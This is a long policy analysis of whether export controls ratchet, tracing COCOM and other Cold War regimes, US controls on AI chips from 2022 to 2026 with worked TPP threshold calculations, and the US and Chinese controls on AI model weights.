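Older regimes expanded their controls in similar ways. COCOM's members agreed in 1954 to control goods passing through their territory, and in 1998 the Wassenaar members ended the exemption that had let some of them leave mass-market encryption uncontrolled.

Evasion can also end a control. When buyers began to link ordinary computers into clusters, the government raised its limit rather than extend controls to ordinary computers. Whether evasion expands or ends a control probably depends on what the workaround uses, because officials can extend a rule to special equipment from a few manufacturers much more easily than to goods that millions of people buy.

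### Blame for the harmful export, silence about the lost sale

An official who approves an export that later turns up in a weapon can expect a congressional hearing, but few people will ever hear about the sale a company loses when an official blocks a harmless export. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* (2026), Reinsch writes that the consequences of controlling too little are obvious, while those of controlling too much are just as dire but harder to explain.

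*Export Controls: The Perennial Debate Continues* describes how the argument over controls goes inside government. Those who want a control say that an uncontrolled item "could" cause a security problem. Their opponents reply that the chance is close to zero, but they often lose because nobody can show that it is exactly zero.

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a buyer will divert a machine to a weapons program, causing $2 billion in damage, and that blocking the sale would cost the maker $10 million in profit. The expected damage is only $2 million, so the country does better on average by allowing the sale. But an official faces a small risk of scandal by allowing it and almost none by blocking it.

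Actual scandals fit this pattern. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, American politicians were outraged that its units had used trucks from a factory with Western equipment. Critics can also cite routine approvals as failures. Tom's Hardware reported that a former Pentagon analyst saw the high approval rate for technology exports to China as proof that the policy had failed.

Officials approve most applications, which is evidence against the blame theory. Kuttner's *Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a critique of the controls written around 1991, puts US refusals at only 1 to 2 percent. Not every agency leans toward caution either. Nazak Nikakhtar, acting head of BIS in the Trump administration, complained that Commerce Department career staff found it hard to stop thinking about promoting exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Biden, Trump Officials Say More Actions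 Expected to Constrain China Tech* (2024).

Both sets of facts make sense if fear of blame affects the list more than it affects individual decisions. Keeping an item on the list protects officials because they can review every sale, and they can still approve nearly all of them. Exporters, however, face delays. Kuttner reports that the average application took 54 days, and that about 90 percent of individual applications were for ordinary trade among Western countries. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of chip and information technology companies, 56 percent reported average waits of more than 180 days, and 54 percent said they had lost business because of delays.

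### Entries that nobody has to remove

According to Evans, proposals to add an item usually come from governments, often from defense ministries, while proposals to remove one usually start with a company that has to apply for licenses when its foreign competitors do not. Evans also notes that several governments have vetoed every change to a shared list in a given year to make a political point. An item therefore tends to come off only if a company still sells it, finds the license costly and persuades its government, which must then persuade the others. An obsolete item can stay on the list for years because nobody cares enough to have it removed.

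The law made removal harder still. In 1990, anyone who wanted to take an item off the US list had to show that it would not improve Soviet military capabilities, according to *Controls Still Needed on High Technology Exports to the U.S.S.R* (McLaughlin 1990), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

The agencies also did not have to review what they already controlled. GAO found in 2008 that neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department had assessed its controls in recent years, and both maintained that the system needed no fundamental change. BIS began to set up a regular review only in 2007 (*Establishment of a Regularized Commerce Control List Review Process*). Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush both attempted substantial reforms, but disagreements between agencies, slow bureaucracies and opposition in Congress blocked them, according to the American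 Security Project (2010), a think tank.

The National Academies' 2009 review of US controls, *Beyond "Fortress America"*, concluded that items "rarely came off the lists". It found that officials needed little effort to add a new technology and a great deal to correct an outdated entry.

The same review found that the number of entries on the US dual-use list grew from 1995 to 2008. The growth was at most about 13 percent, since every count falls on a chart that runs from 450 to 510. The review acknowledges that the number of entries is a poor measure of the list's scope. If officials decontrol part of an entry, they may have to split the rest into two, so a loosening adds to the count. Loosening can also leave the count unchanged, as when the United States raised its computer limit from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in those years without deleting the entry.

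Thresholds that nobody raises go out of date too. By 2009 US rules controlled computers rated above 0.75 weighted teraflops, the measure that had replaced MTOPS. The National Academies pointed out that instructions were available online for linking eight PlayStation 3 processors, which together could reach one teraflop. An aging threshold eventually draws opposition, though, because it comes to cover products with many buyers and large manufacturers, so entries for products with small markets are the most likely to stay out of date.

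### What makes controls shrink

The largest contraction came after Western governments changed their minds about Soviet intentions. COCOM removed about two thirds of its industrial entries in 1990 and 1991. In August 1990 McLaughlin counted 30,000 Soviet nuclear warheads and 4.5 million troops, and argued that the West should ease controls only as those numbers fell, but Western governments eased them without waiting for the reductions.

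Writing a new list from scratch also made it easier for COCOM's members to drop items. A single government could block a removal from the old list, but the National Academies panel explains that a single government could also keep an item off the new one. The panel also credited strong presidential leadership for the cuts, which is some evidence that inertia protects entries mainly when no senior official is paying attention.

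Allied refusal has cut shared lists more than once. Britain ended the China differential by ignoring it, and in 1982 European governments told their companies to defy American sanctions and honor their Soviet pipeline contracts. By 1989 some members of the West German parliament proposed abolishing COCOM. Refusal still works to some extent. The Biden administration gave the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to keep supplying their factories in China.

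But when allies refuse to cooperate, the United States may also try to regulate their companies directly, as the Reagan administration did in 1982. That attempt failed, but the United States has much more leverage over chips, because almost every chip factory in the world uses some US tools or design software. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands limited its exports of chipmaking technology to China only "under significant duress".

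Foreign availability is partly a result of the controls themselves. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, argued in testimony that controls by the United States alone give companies a reason to develop the technology elsewhere without American content. Over time, the controls stop fewer buyers and cost American firms more. In 2025 the United States restricted exports of chip-design software to China for only a few weeks, but Beijing moved money into Chinese suppliers and kept trying to replace the American programs after the restriction ended, according to CSIS.

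Foreign availability alone has rarely been enough to remove controls, as the long life of the satellite controls shows. It counts for more when a large industry complains. In 1990 the computer makers IBM and Digital Equipment and the telephone company AT&T were among the companies pressing for looser rules, and in June the House of Representatives voted 312 to 86 to make officials justify each item afresh. Kuttner notes that many companies hesitate to complain loudly because they will need the same officials' approval for their next shipment. Foreign competitors may even gain when a product is listed. The National Academies observed in 2009 that a country building up its own industry could use an international list to keep American products out of a market.

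Courts have played a small part. Kuttner explains that Congress exempted export controls from the usual rules for making regulations and from ordinary judicial review. That left challengers with constitutional arguments, such as the free-speech claim in the encryption cases. A manufacturer of machine tools has no obvious equivalent to that claim.

Governments can also lift controls in exchange for concessions. In June 2025 the United States lifted new controls, including those on chip-design software, in return for Chinese licenses for rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. That September it extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. China answered two weeks later with sweeping controls, and both sides soon suspended their measures for a year. Lind and Mastanduno describe State Department officials during the Cold War who wanted to ease controls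 in exchange for Soviet agreement on arms control, so CSIS goes too far in saying that the United States had never before treated export controls as bargaining chips.

Bargaining shrinks control lists quickly, but it also rewards governments for imposing controls they would not otherwise want, so that they have something to give up. The other side can learn to do the same. China modeled its 2020 export control law on the American one and later claimed authority over foreign goods that contain Chinese rare earths.

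### Growing threats or a ratchet?

A simpler explanation is that controls grow because the dangers do. New technologies appear, some of them have military uses, and governments respond. Wolf warns about the drawbacks of a country acting alone but still thinks the aims of export controls should expand. On this view, a longer list is not in itself a sign that something is wrong.

Førland argues that if Western governments really believed Moscow was bent on expansion, they should have cut off trade with Eastern Europe altogether. West European governments did not, probably because they feared the political and economic consequences. By the same logic, once the West judged Soviet intentions differently, it should have controlled only arms and goods mainly useful to armies. So even in his account, the threat alone did not determine how far controls went.

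This explanation predicts that controls will fall all the way back once the threat recedes, and the most direct test is whether they do. COCOM's list gained 199 items in the 26 months to January 1952, about eight a month, then lost 167 of them over the next six and a half years, about two a month. The industrial list shrank faster in 1990 and 1991, by roughly five entries a month. So contraction can be nearly as quick as growth, but the 1950s figures suggest that it often lags behind the easing of a crisis by years. In 1953 the list would have looked like a ratchet, but most of the added items were gone by 1958.

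Comparing controls that addressed the same threat under different rules would also help. Computer and satellite controls come close to this, although the rocket scandal gave Congress a particular reason to worry about satellites. The threat alone cannot explain why the two sets of controls moved in opposite directions.

The entries that survive on a list are a third kind of evidence. If officials are responding to danger, the remaining items should be the ones that matter most to an adversary's forces. If entries survive through neglect, the list should also contain items that nobody would add today. GAO found such an item in the 1978–79 review, and the computer threshold of 2009 is another. The Core List of 1991 fits the threat explanation better, because COCOM's members built it around the goods they still considered important. A few examples cannot show which pattern is more common across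 thousands of items.

All these tests require a measure of the threat that does not come from the officials who write the lists. Otherwise almost any control will seem to match the danger, because those officials will have described the danger as great.

### The five cases compared

The table sets out how each measure of scope changed in the five historical cases.

| Case | Items | Thresholds | Reach | Legal powers |
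|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM | 86 in 1949, 285 in 1952, 118 in 1958, 149 in 1976; industrial list about 40 in 1991 | Looser in practice in the 1970s through exceptions; members eased many in 1990 | Stricter for China, then equal, then looser; allies rejected US claims over foreign sales in 1982 | Veto over individual sales ended in 1994; national laws remained |
| Missiles | Annex grew | 500 kg and 300 km since 1987; US eased its treatment of slow drones in 2020 | Extended to chemical and biological weapons in 1992; US eased sales to partners from 2020 | US catch-all control since 1990; now a duty for every member |
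| Encryption | Main entries stayed; hacking tools added in 2013 | 40 bits in 1992; no limit for most civilian buyers from 2000 | Narrowed mainly to foreign governments and embargoed countries | Executive order of 1996 remained |
| Computers | Entry stayed | 195 MTOPS in 1992; 190,000 in 2002 | Same limit for nearly all countries from 2003 | Congress added notices and reports in 1997; president could still raise the limit |
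| Satellites | On the munitions list from 1999; most moved back in 2014 | No single figure | Near the 1998 level for most countries; stricter for China | President lost the power to reclassify in 1998 and regained it under the defense act for 2013, with a condition on China |

The items that export controls cover, and the thresholds they set, mostly tighten and loosen over time. COCOM's list and the satellite controls both expanded and then contracted. The limits on encryption and computers loosened enormously, although both stayed on the control lists. The exception is the missile annex, which grew while its accompanying threshold never changed.

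The reach of controls has followed no single pattern. Controls have often come to cover fewer countries, and they eased for most buyers of encryption, computers and satellites. Other kinds of reach have lasted. In 1994 the United States added controls on deemed exports, which extended its lists to laboratories and classrooms at home, according to the National Academies. Catch-all controls have also spread. According to Evans, the Australia Group adopted them in 2002 and the missile regime in 2003.

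Legal powers come closest to a ratchet. The Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed several times, most recently in 2001, and Congress repeatedly failed to replace it. The lapses could have ended the dual-use controls, but presidents kept the regulations in force under an emergency law, on the ground that the act's expiry was itself an "unusual and extraordinary threat". The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 then made the powers permanent.

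There are exceptions, since the United States lost its veto over allied sales when COCOM closed, and Congress sometimes took powers from the president, as it did with satellites. Supporters of the threat explanation can also point out that nuclear proliferation outlived the Cold War, so keeping the catch-all control was reasonable. Their explanation is weaker for powers that officials later used for other purposes. The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959, but it became a major tool against Chinese chip companies only some sixty years later. In 1990 the Commerce Department sent a letter to stop furnaces from reaching Iraq's nuclear program, and by 2025 it was using the same kind of letter to hold back ethane in a trade dispute.

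## How have US controls on AI chips changed since 2022?

By late 2026, US controls on AI chips covered more products and more countries than they had in October 2022, but they did not expand steadily. BIS widened them in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and in January 2025 it issued a worldwide license requirement that it never enforced. In 2025 and early 2026 it loosened restrictions on sales to China, and in November 2026 it added license requirements for five more countries.

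The Biden administration had promised a small yard with a high fence, meaning strict controls on a few technologies, and the first chip rule came fairly close. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added one entry for AI chips, 3A090, and another, 4A090, for computers that contain them. Both were aimed almost entirely at exports to China, and BIS would refuse most license applications. The rule also extended the controls to foreign-made chips through new foreign direct product rules and required Americans to get a license before helping China make advanced chips. But the controls already reached beyond chips to some chipmaking equipment. A year later BIS widened them, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, summed up the update as a "bigger yard" and a "higher fence".

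### How BIS rates a chip

BIS rates AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Many chips can do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by bit length gives a similar rating at either length.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which set out the formula, gives an example. A chip reaches the limit of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits. If the ratings at different lengths disagree, the highest one counts. Three Nvidia chips come out as follows:

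- The A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations at 16 bits. Its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992, just above the limit.
- The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs 296 trillion at 8 bits. Its TPP is 296 × 8, or 2,368, about half the limit.
- The H200, released in 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. Its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the limit. The older H100 has the same processor and the same rating.

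TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) lists the H200's speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second, 13 times that of the H20. That figure appears to assume that half the numbers being processed are zeros, which the chip can skip. BIS does not count the speedup from skipping zeros, so by its measure the ratio is about 6.7. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also puts the ratio at over six.

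### The main steps

The causes in the last column are judgments based on the events around each change.

| Date | Change | Direction | Stated reason | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licenses for AI chips going to China | Wider | Military modernization, weapons design, surveillance | Rivalry with China; no single crisis |
| October 2023 | New thresholds; 43 more countries | Wider | Workarounds and diversion | Loophole |
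| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory; 24 types of chipmaking equipment | Wider | China's ability to make its own advanced chips | Loophole |
| January 2025 | Worldwide license for advanced chips | Wider, on paper | Keep chips from adversaries and spread AI among trusted users | Loophole |
| April 2025 | License for the H20 | Wider | Use in Chinese supercomputers | Loophole |
| May 2025 | BIS declines to enforce the worldwide license | Narrower | Burden on companies and harm to relations with other countries | Lobbying and allied protest |
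| July–August 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 | Narrower | Part of a trade deal | Trade deal and lobbying |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | Narrower | US leadership in AI | Lobbying and revenue |
| November 2026 | Licenses for five more countries; end of the worldwide license | Wider in practice, narrower on paper | Diversion | Loophole and political pressure |

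### Nvidia's chips for China

In 2022 BIS argued that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and run surveillance. It said controls based on end use could not address this because China's policy of fusing military and civilian industry made it hard to tell what an item was for. It therefore issued the rule without first seeking public comment. BIS later said that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

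A chip fell under the 2022 entry only if it had both enough processing power and a fast enough connection to other chips. The connection threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide. Nvidia slowed the connection on its chips without reducing their peak performance, and legally sold the resulting A800 and H800 in China. BIS concluded that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the ones it had banned.

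In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added a test for performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its processor in square millimeters. A chip now needed a full license if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92.

The density test stops buyers from replacing one big chip with several small ones. Suppose a designer cut an A100, which measures about 826 square millimeters, into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but BIS would still control it because its density would be the same as the original's, about 6.0.

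A second tier covered less powerful data center chips, which exporters could send to China only after notifying BIS. It applied to chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400. Its processor measures about 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of about 2.9, just under 3.2. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, described Nvidia's new chips as "perfectly straddling the line".

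Most of the 43 countries that BIS added in October 2023 are in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. BIS cited the purchases by Chinese subsidiaries and reports that Chinese companies were using data centers outside China. It would refuse most sales to the added countries that were under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. It would normally approve sales to the rest, except to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. Sales to those companies now needed a license anywhere in the world. CSET notes that BIS had never before used a buyer's headquarters in this way.

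Some parts of the rule were narrower. BIS exempted chips not meant for data centers if their TPP was below 4,800, which covers most gaming chips. It also replaced a vague clause on any other item of similar performance with a list of named entries. These changes responded to some of the 43 comments BIS had received on the first rule. One commenter had complained that only a small group of experts could understand that rule. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation.

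### Memory, and a license for the whole world

AI chips need memory that can feed them data quickly, usually high-bandwidth memory, which has a very wide connection to the processor. Total processing performance (TPP) does not measure memory. Chinese companies could still buy high-bandwidth memory abroad and combine it with their own processors until December 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed export controls on the memory itself and on more of the equipment for making chips. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also extended US authority over equipment made abroad.

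The Biden administration went much further in its last days. In January 2025 BIS required a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere, and the same rule created the first control-list entry for model weights. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Buyers in the first tier were exempt, those in the second could expect approval, and those in the third, which included China, could expect refusal. BIS aimed to build a "trusted technology ecosystem", a phrase quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule would also have made it harder for China to get computing power from data centers abroad.

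Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. On May 13, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. But it left the text in the regulations for another 18 months, and exporters were unsure which parts still applied. In May 2026 BIS had to remind them that the older requirements, including licenses for exports to Chinese companies abroad, were still in force.

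A less visible rule from the same week survived. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories that make chips for other companies to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless the designer has BIS's approval or the factory can show otherwise. BIS put the burden of proof on the companies because it is difficult for a factory to tell from a design file how powerful a chip will be.

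### Selling to China again

The H20 was well below the limits on processing power but had more memory bandwidth than the H100, which suits it to inference, the running of a model after training. In *The H20 Problem*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favors strict controls, found the H20 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference and called on BIS to block it. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license for China, citing the risk that it would end up in a supercomputer there.

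The ban lasted about three months. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied against it, and in July the administration agreed to license the chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal in which China resumed exports of rare earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these chips in China. China then discouraged purchases, and according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), its regulators banned imports of the H20 and another reduced Nvidia chip, apparently to help domestic chipmakers.

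In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the much more powerful H200, with a 25 percent surcharge. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. Under the revision, BIS reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips, and that it will ship no more than half as much to China as to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample.

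BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities in other countries, so a Chinese company may find it easier to get H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Frankfurt.

BIS justified the new policy by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Money was probably at least as important, since TechInsights put possible Chinese demand at $40 billion to $50 billion. Supporters of the sales argue that refusing them hands the Chinese market to Huawei and other domestic companies. The Institute for Progress replies that Chinese factories cannot meet demand, so American chips would add to China's computing power rather than replace local production. It also expects the Chinese government to protect its chipmakers whatever the US does, and China's import ban on the H20 supports that.

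### Five more countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in those countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt only if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule also restricts data centers that sell computing power to Chinese companies, and it finally removes the worldwide license requirement from the regulations.

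The worldwide rule had put all five countries in its middle tier, so BIS brought back a small part of that rule's reach as it repealed the rest. The controls were now wider than the ones it had been enforcing the week before.

The stated reason is credible. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson 2026) reports that the company Megaspeed had arranged $12 billion of Nvidia chip deals, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Politics probably affected the timing. Morrison Foerster notes that people were predicting intense scrutiny from Congress, and Democrats had just won both houses. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, so the Bureau did not control the drafting.

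### Whether the controls bite

Supporters' best evidence for the controls is how few AI chips China can make. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress projected that China would produce 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. It also estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China that year. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut this lead to between about 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how well American companies use the newest chips' 4-bit mode. These forecasts come from an organization that campaigns for controls, but even a 21-fold lead would be large.

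A second estimate is for individual chips rather than total supply. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the loosening could shrink the performance gap between uncontrolled and controlled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

Chinese companies have adapted by designing their own chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of 12,032, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, a news explainer that draws on the Institute for Progress. That is about three quarters of the H200's rating and two and a half times the American limit of 4,800. A comparable chip therefore exists, which meets the loosest standard of foreign availability. Under the stricter definition in the 1979 act, a country must be able to get enough of them, and it is much less clear that China can. Patel, Kourabi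 and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, identify high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck on Huawei's output, which suggests that the December 2024 control restricted an important input. The controls cannot explain the whole gap, though, because China's chip industry was already behind in 2022.

Chinese output is also growing. The Institute for Progress cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would make 2.75 times as many processors for Huawei in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first. It did not expect Huawei to produce a chip equal to the H200 before the end of 2027.

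Nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring into China. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide that the controls could be either leaky or fairly effective. If the true figure was near the top, the Institute for Progress's no-smuggling forecast overstates the American lead.

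Companies have evaded the controls on chipmaking tools too. In February 2026 the American equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million after moving assembly and testing to South Korea to keep selling to a customer on the Entity List. It had wrongly concluded that the finished machines were outside US rules.

### What has moved on each measure

The rivalry with China is ongoing, so the changes so far cannot show whether the controls would loosen after it ended. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend of expansion, "albeit in fits and starts". That is true by some measures of scope but doubtful by others.

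The list of controlled items has almost only grown. BIS began with chips, computers and some chipmaking equipment, then added less powerful chips, memory and more equipment. The main entry it has removed is the one for model weights. The H200 is still on the list because the January 2026 rule changed only how officials review license applications.

It is harder to tell whether the thresholds have tightened, because chips keep getting faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data center chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a limit of 4,800 set in October 2022 would have had to rise to about 23,000 by January 2026 to keep pace, which is close to the 21,000 ceiling for case-by-case review. But chips just below 21,000 still need a license, whereas chips below the 2022 limit did not. BIS has not changed its lower limits since October 2023, and by the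 same calculation they had become more than four times stricter relative to new chips by November 2026.

US controls on AI chips have expanded since 2022 and then partly contracted. The license requirement covered China in 2022, 44 countries in 2023, and, on paper, almost the whole world in January 2025. After November 2026 it covered about 50 countries. This looks like a ratchet, but BIS never enforced the January 2025 requirement, so the 2023 level is a better baseline, and coverage has grown only modestly since then. Additions to the Entity List have slowed sharply. BIS added 264 Chinese companies alone in 2024, 143 organizations of all nationalities in 2025, and none in the first half of 2026.

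Legal powers have grown, with little sign of being cut back. BIS took these steps under existing law, mainly the 2018 act, which lets it change the rules without first asking for comments. Its enforcement budget rose by $44 million for 2026, and it has asked for another $215 million, which would more than double its enforcement team.

The foreign direct product rule for chips is the clearest example of a control that has survived. In 2022 it covered foreign-made chips going to China, and in 2023 it covered chips going to the longer list of countries or to companies based in embargoed countries. The January 2025 rule extended it to chips going anywhere. In November 2026 BIS repealed most of the January 2025 rule but kept this worldwide coverage.

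If a Taiwanese factory made a chip with American tools and sold it to a Thai company, US regulations applied under the 2023 version only if a company from an embargoed country was involved. Under the worldwide version, they apply to the chip wherever it goes, although the seller needs a license only if BIS requires one for the destination or the buyer. So when BIS added Thailand to the list, Taiwanese-made chips going there immediately needed a license. The secretary of commerce can now designate more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, and foreign-made chips going to those countries would also need a license immediately.

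## What controls have governments written for model weights?

The United States put model weights on its control list in January 2025, never enforced the control, and deleted it in November 2026. China proposed its own control in October 2026. It was still a draft when the comment period closed on November 15, but Chinese companies already have to register exports of the technologies it lists. Both governments set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations and exempted models whose weights are already public.

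### What entry 4E091 covered

The US entry, 4E091, was part of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the same rule that required a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere. The entry covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. BIS defined parameters as any values a model learns in training, which most people call weights.

The count included the main training run and any later training, such as fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task. It left out collecting and selecting data. BIS illustrated the count with a simple network in which every input connects to every output. Each piece of training data takes six operations per parameter: two to compute the output and four to work out how to correct the parameters.

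The same rule of thumb roughly holds for much larger models. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses all of them on every word fragment it reads, and trains on 15 trillion fragments. Training it would take 6 × 1 trillion × 15 trillion operations, or 9 × 10²⁵, which is just under the limit. With 17 trillion fragments, the total would be 1.02 × 10²⁶, and the entry would cover the weights.

Developers often train a new model partly on text written by an older one, which could have let them split the work between two models and stay under the limit. BIS therefore required developers to count the operations spent generating unpublished data from a single model if more than 10 percent of the new model's training operations used that data. If the older model's weights were also unpublished, developers had to count the operations spent training it too.

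For example, a company might train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of them on private text written by its older, closed model. If training the older model took 7 × 10²⁵ operations and writing the text took 0.1 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.31 × 10²⁶, and the entry covers the new model. If the text had come from an open-weight model, the total would be 6.1 × 10²⁵.

### Who could receive the weights

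The license requirement applied to every country, but BIS named 18 allies and partners, including Germany, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, for which it would normally approve applications. It would normally refuse applications for everywhere else. (One passage of its explanation says that it would presume denial for every application, but the passage that cites the licensing regulation makes an exception for the 18.)

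Most companies from the favored countries would not have needed to apply for a license. An exception let exporters send weights to companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18, even if the data center was in another country. It did not cover data centers in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The recipient had to meet security conditions, which BIS postponed until January 15, 2026.

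An American developer could therefore keep its model in its own data center in Brazil, but it needed a license to give the weights to a Brazilian company, and BIS would probably have refused. Brazilian customers could still use the model through an app or API, because the rule put no new limits on remote access. BIS also waived the deemed export requirement for employees of companies from the favored countries, so an Indian engineer at an American laboratory could handle the weights without a license.

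BIS extended the control to weights produced abroad by writing a foreign direct product rule for them. It reasoned that nobody could train a model of this size without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. Foreign direct product rules already covered goods from foreign factories that used American equipment, so BIS treated the chips as a "major component" of a plant and the weights as the plant's product.

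If a Japanese company had used Nvidia chips in Japan to train a model above the limit, it would have needed an American license to send the weights to an Indian company. Training the model further on chips outside US control would not have removed this requirement.

BIS also gave American cloud providers a warning sign to look for. If the US subsidiary of a company from outside the favored countries used a provider's chips to train a model above the limit, the provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. A provider that did not ask risked helping the customer break the law.

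### Why BIS wanted the control

BIS wanted to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. The architecture and code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. The controls on weights and chips reinforced each other because a government without access to either could not use the most advanced models independently.

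The bureau also stressed that a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent use of everything a model can do. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but someone who has the weights can remove these safeguards more easily. BIS added that slowing the spread of models would give the government time to understand each generation and prepare for its risks.

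BIS considered foreign availability when it chose the limit. Models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so BIS judged that controlling them would be useless. This approach was more careful than the 1996 encryption policy, for which President Clinton told officials that they did not need to consider foreign availability.

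BIS gave less evidence that 10²⁶ was the right figure. It cited intelligence and homeland security assessments of the general danger, and wrote that government experts agreed the next generation of models would "significantly reduce the barriers" to dangerous activities. It gave no test result showing that the danger began at that level. It called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures as they became available.

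### Open-weight models and the moving line

BIS exempted all published weights, however much computing power was used to train them. At the time, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open-weight models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought open weights let small research groups study safety and defenses against cyberattacks, and let small companies build products that the large developers did not, such as translation software. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and said the government would keep watching.

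The exemption also covered companies that trained a published model further and kept the result private, as long as the extra training used no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of a second figure, whichever was higher.

That second figure came from an exemption for closed models. BIS did not want to control closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, because an adversary that could download a stronger model would have no reason to steal a weaker one. The entry therefore exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on a set of common benchmarks, using the most efficient published training methods.

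The table shows how changes in the control threshold would have affected two hypothetical closed models. Model A was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and Model B with 6 × 10²⁶.

| Event | Line | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the best open-weight model takes less than 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | Controlled | Controlled |
| A company publishes a model that would take 4 × 10²⁶ to match | 4 × 10²⁶ | Exempt | Controlled |
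| Another company publishes one that would take 8 × 10²⁶ to match | 8 × 10²⁶ | Exempt | Exempt |
| Researchers publish a method that halves the operations needed | 8 × 10²⁶ | Exempt | Exempt |

The line stays the same in the last row because BIS wrote that the number should not fall when training methods improve. The line could therefore only rise, which loosened the control, the reverse of a ratchet. It could rise without any official's decision, whereas presidents had to decide to raise the computer limits around 2000. A Chinese company could have freed American closed models from the control by publishing a strong model. If developers had stopped publishing strong models, though, the line would have stayed where it was while new closed models passed it.

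The threshold counted training operations, so it could overstate or understate a model's capability. BIS noted that closed developers had secret methods that produced more capable models from the same computing power. A developer whose methods were twice as efficient as the published ones could have used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that outperformed an open-weight model trained with 4 × 10²⁶, and the closed model would still have been exempt.

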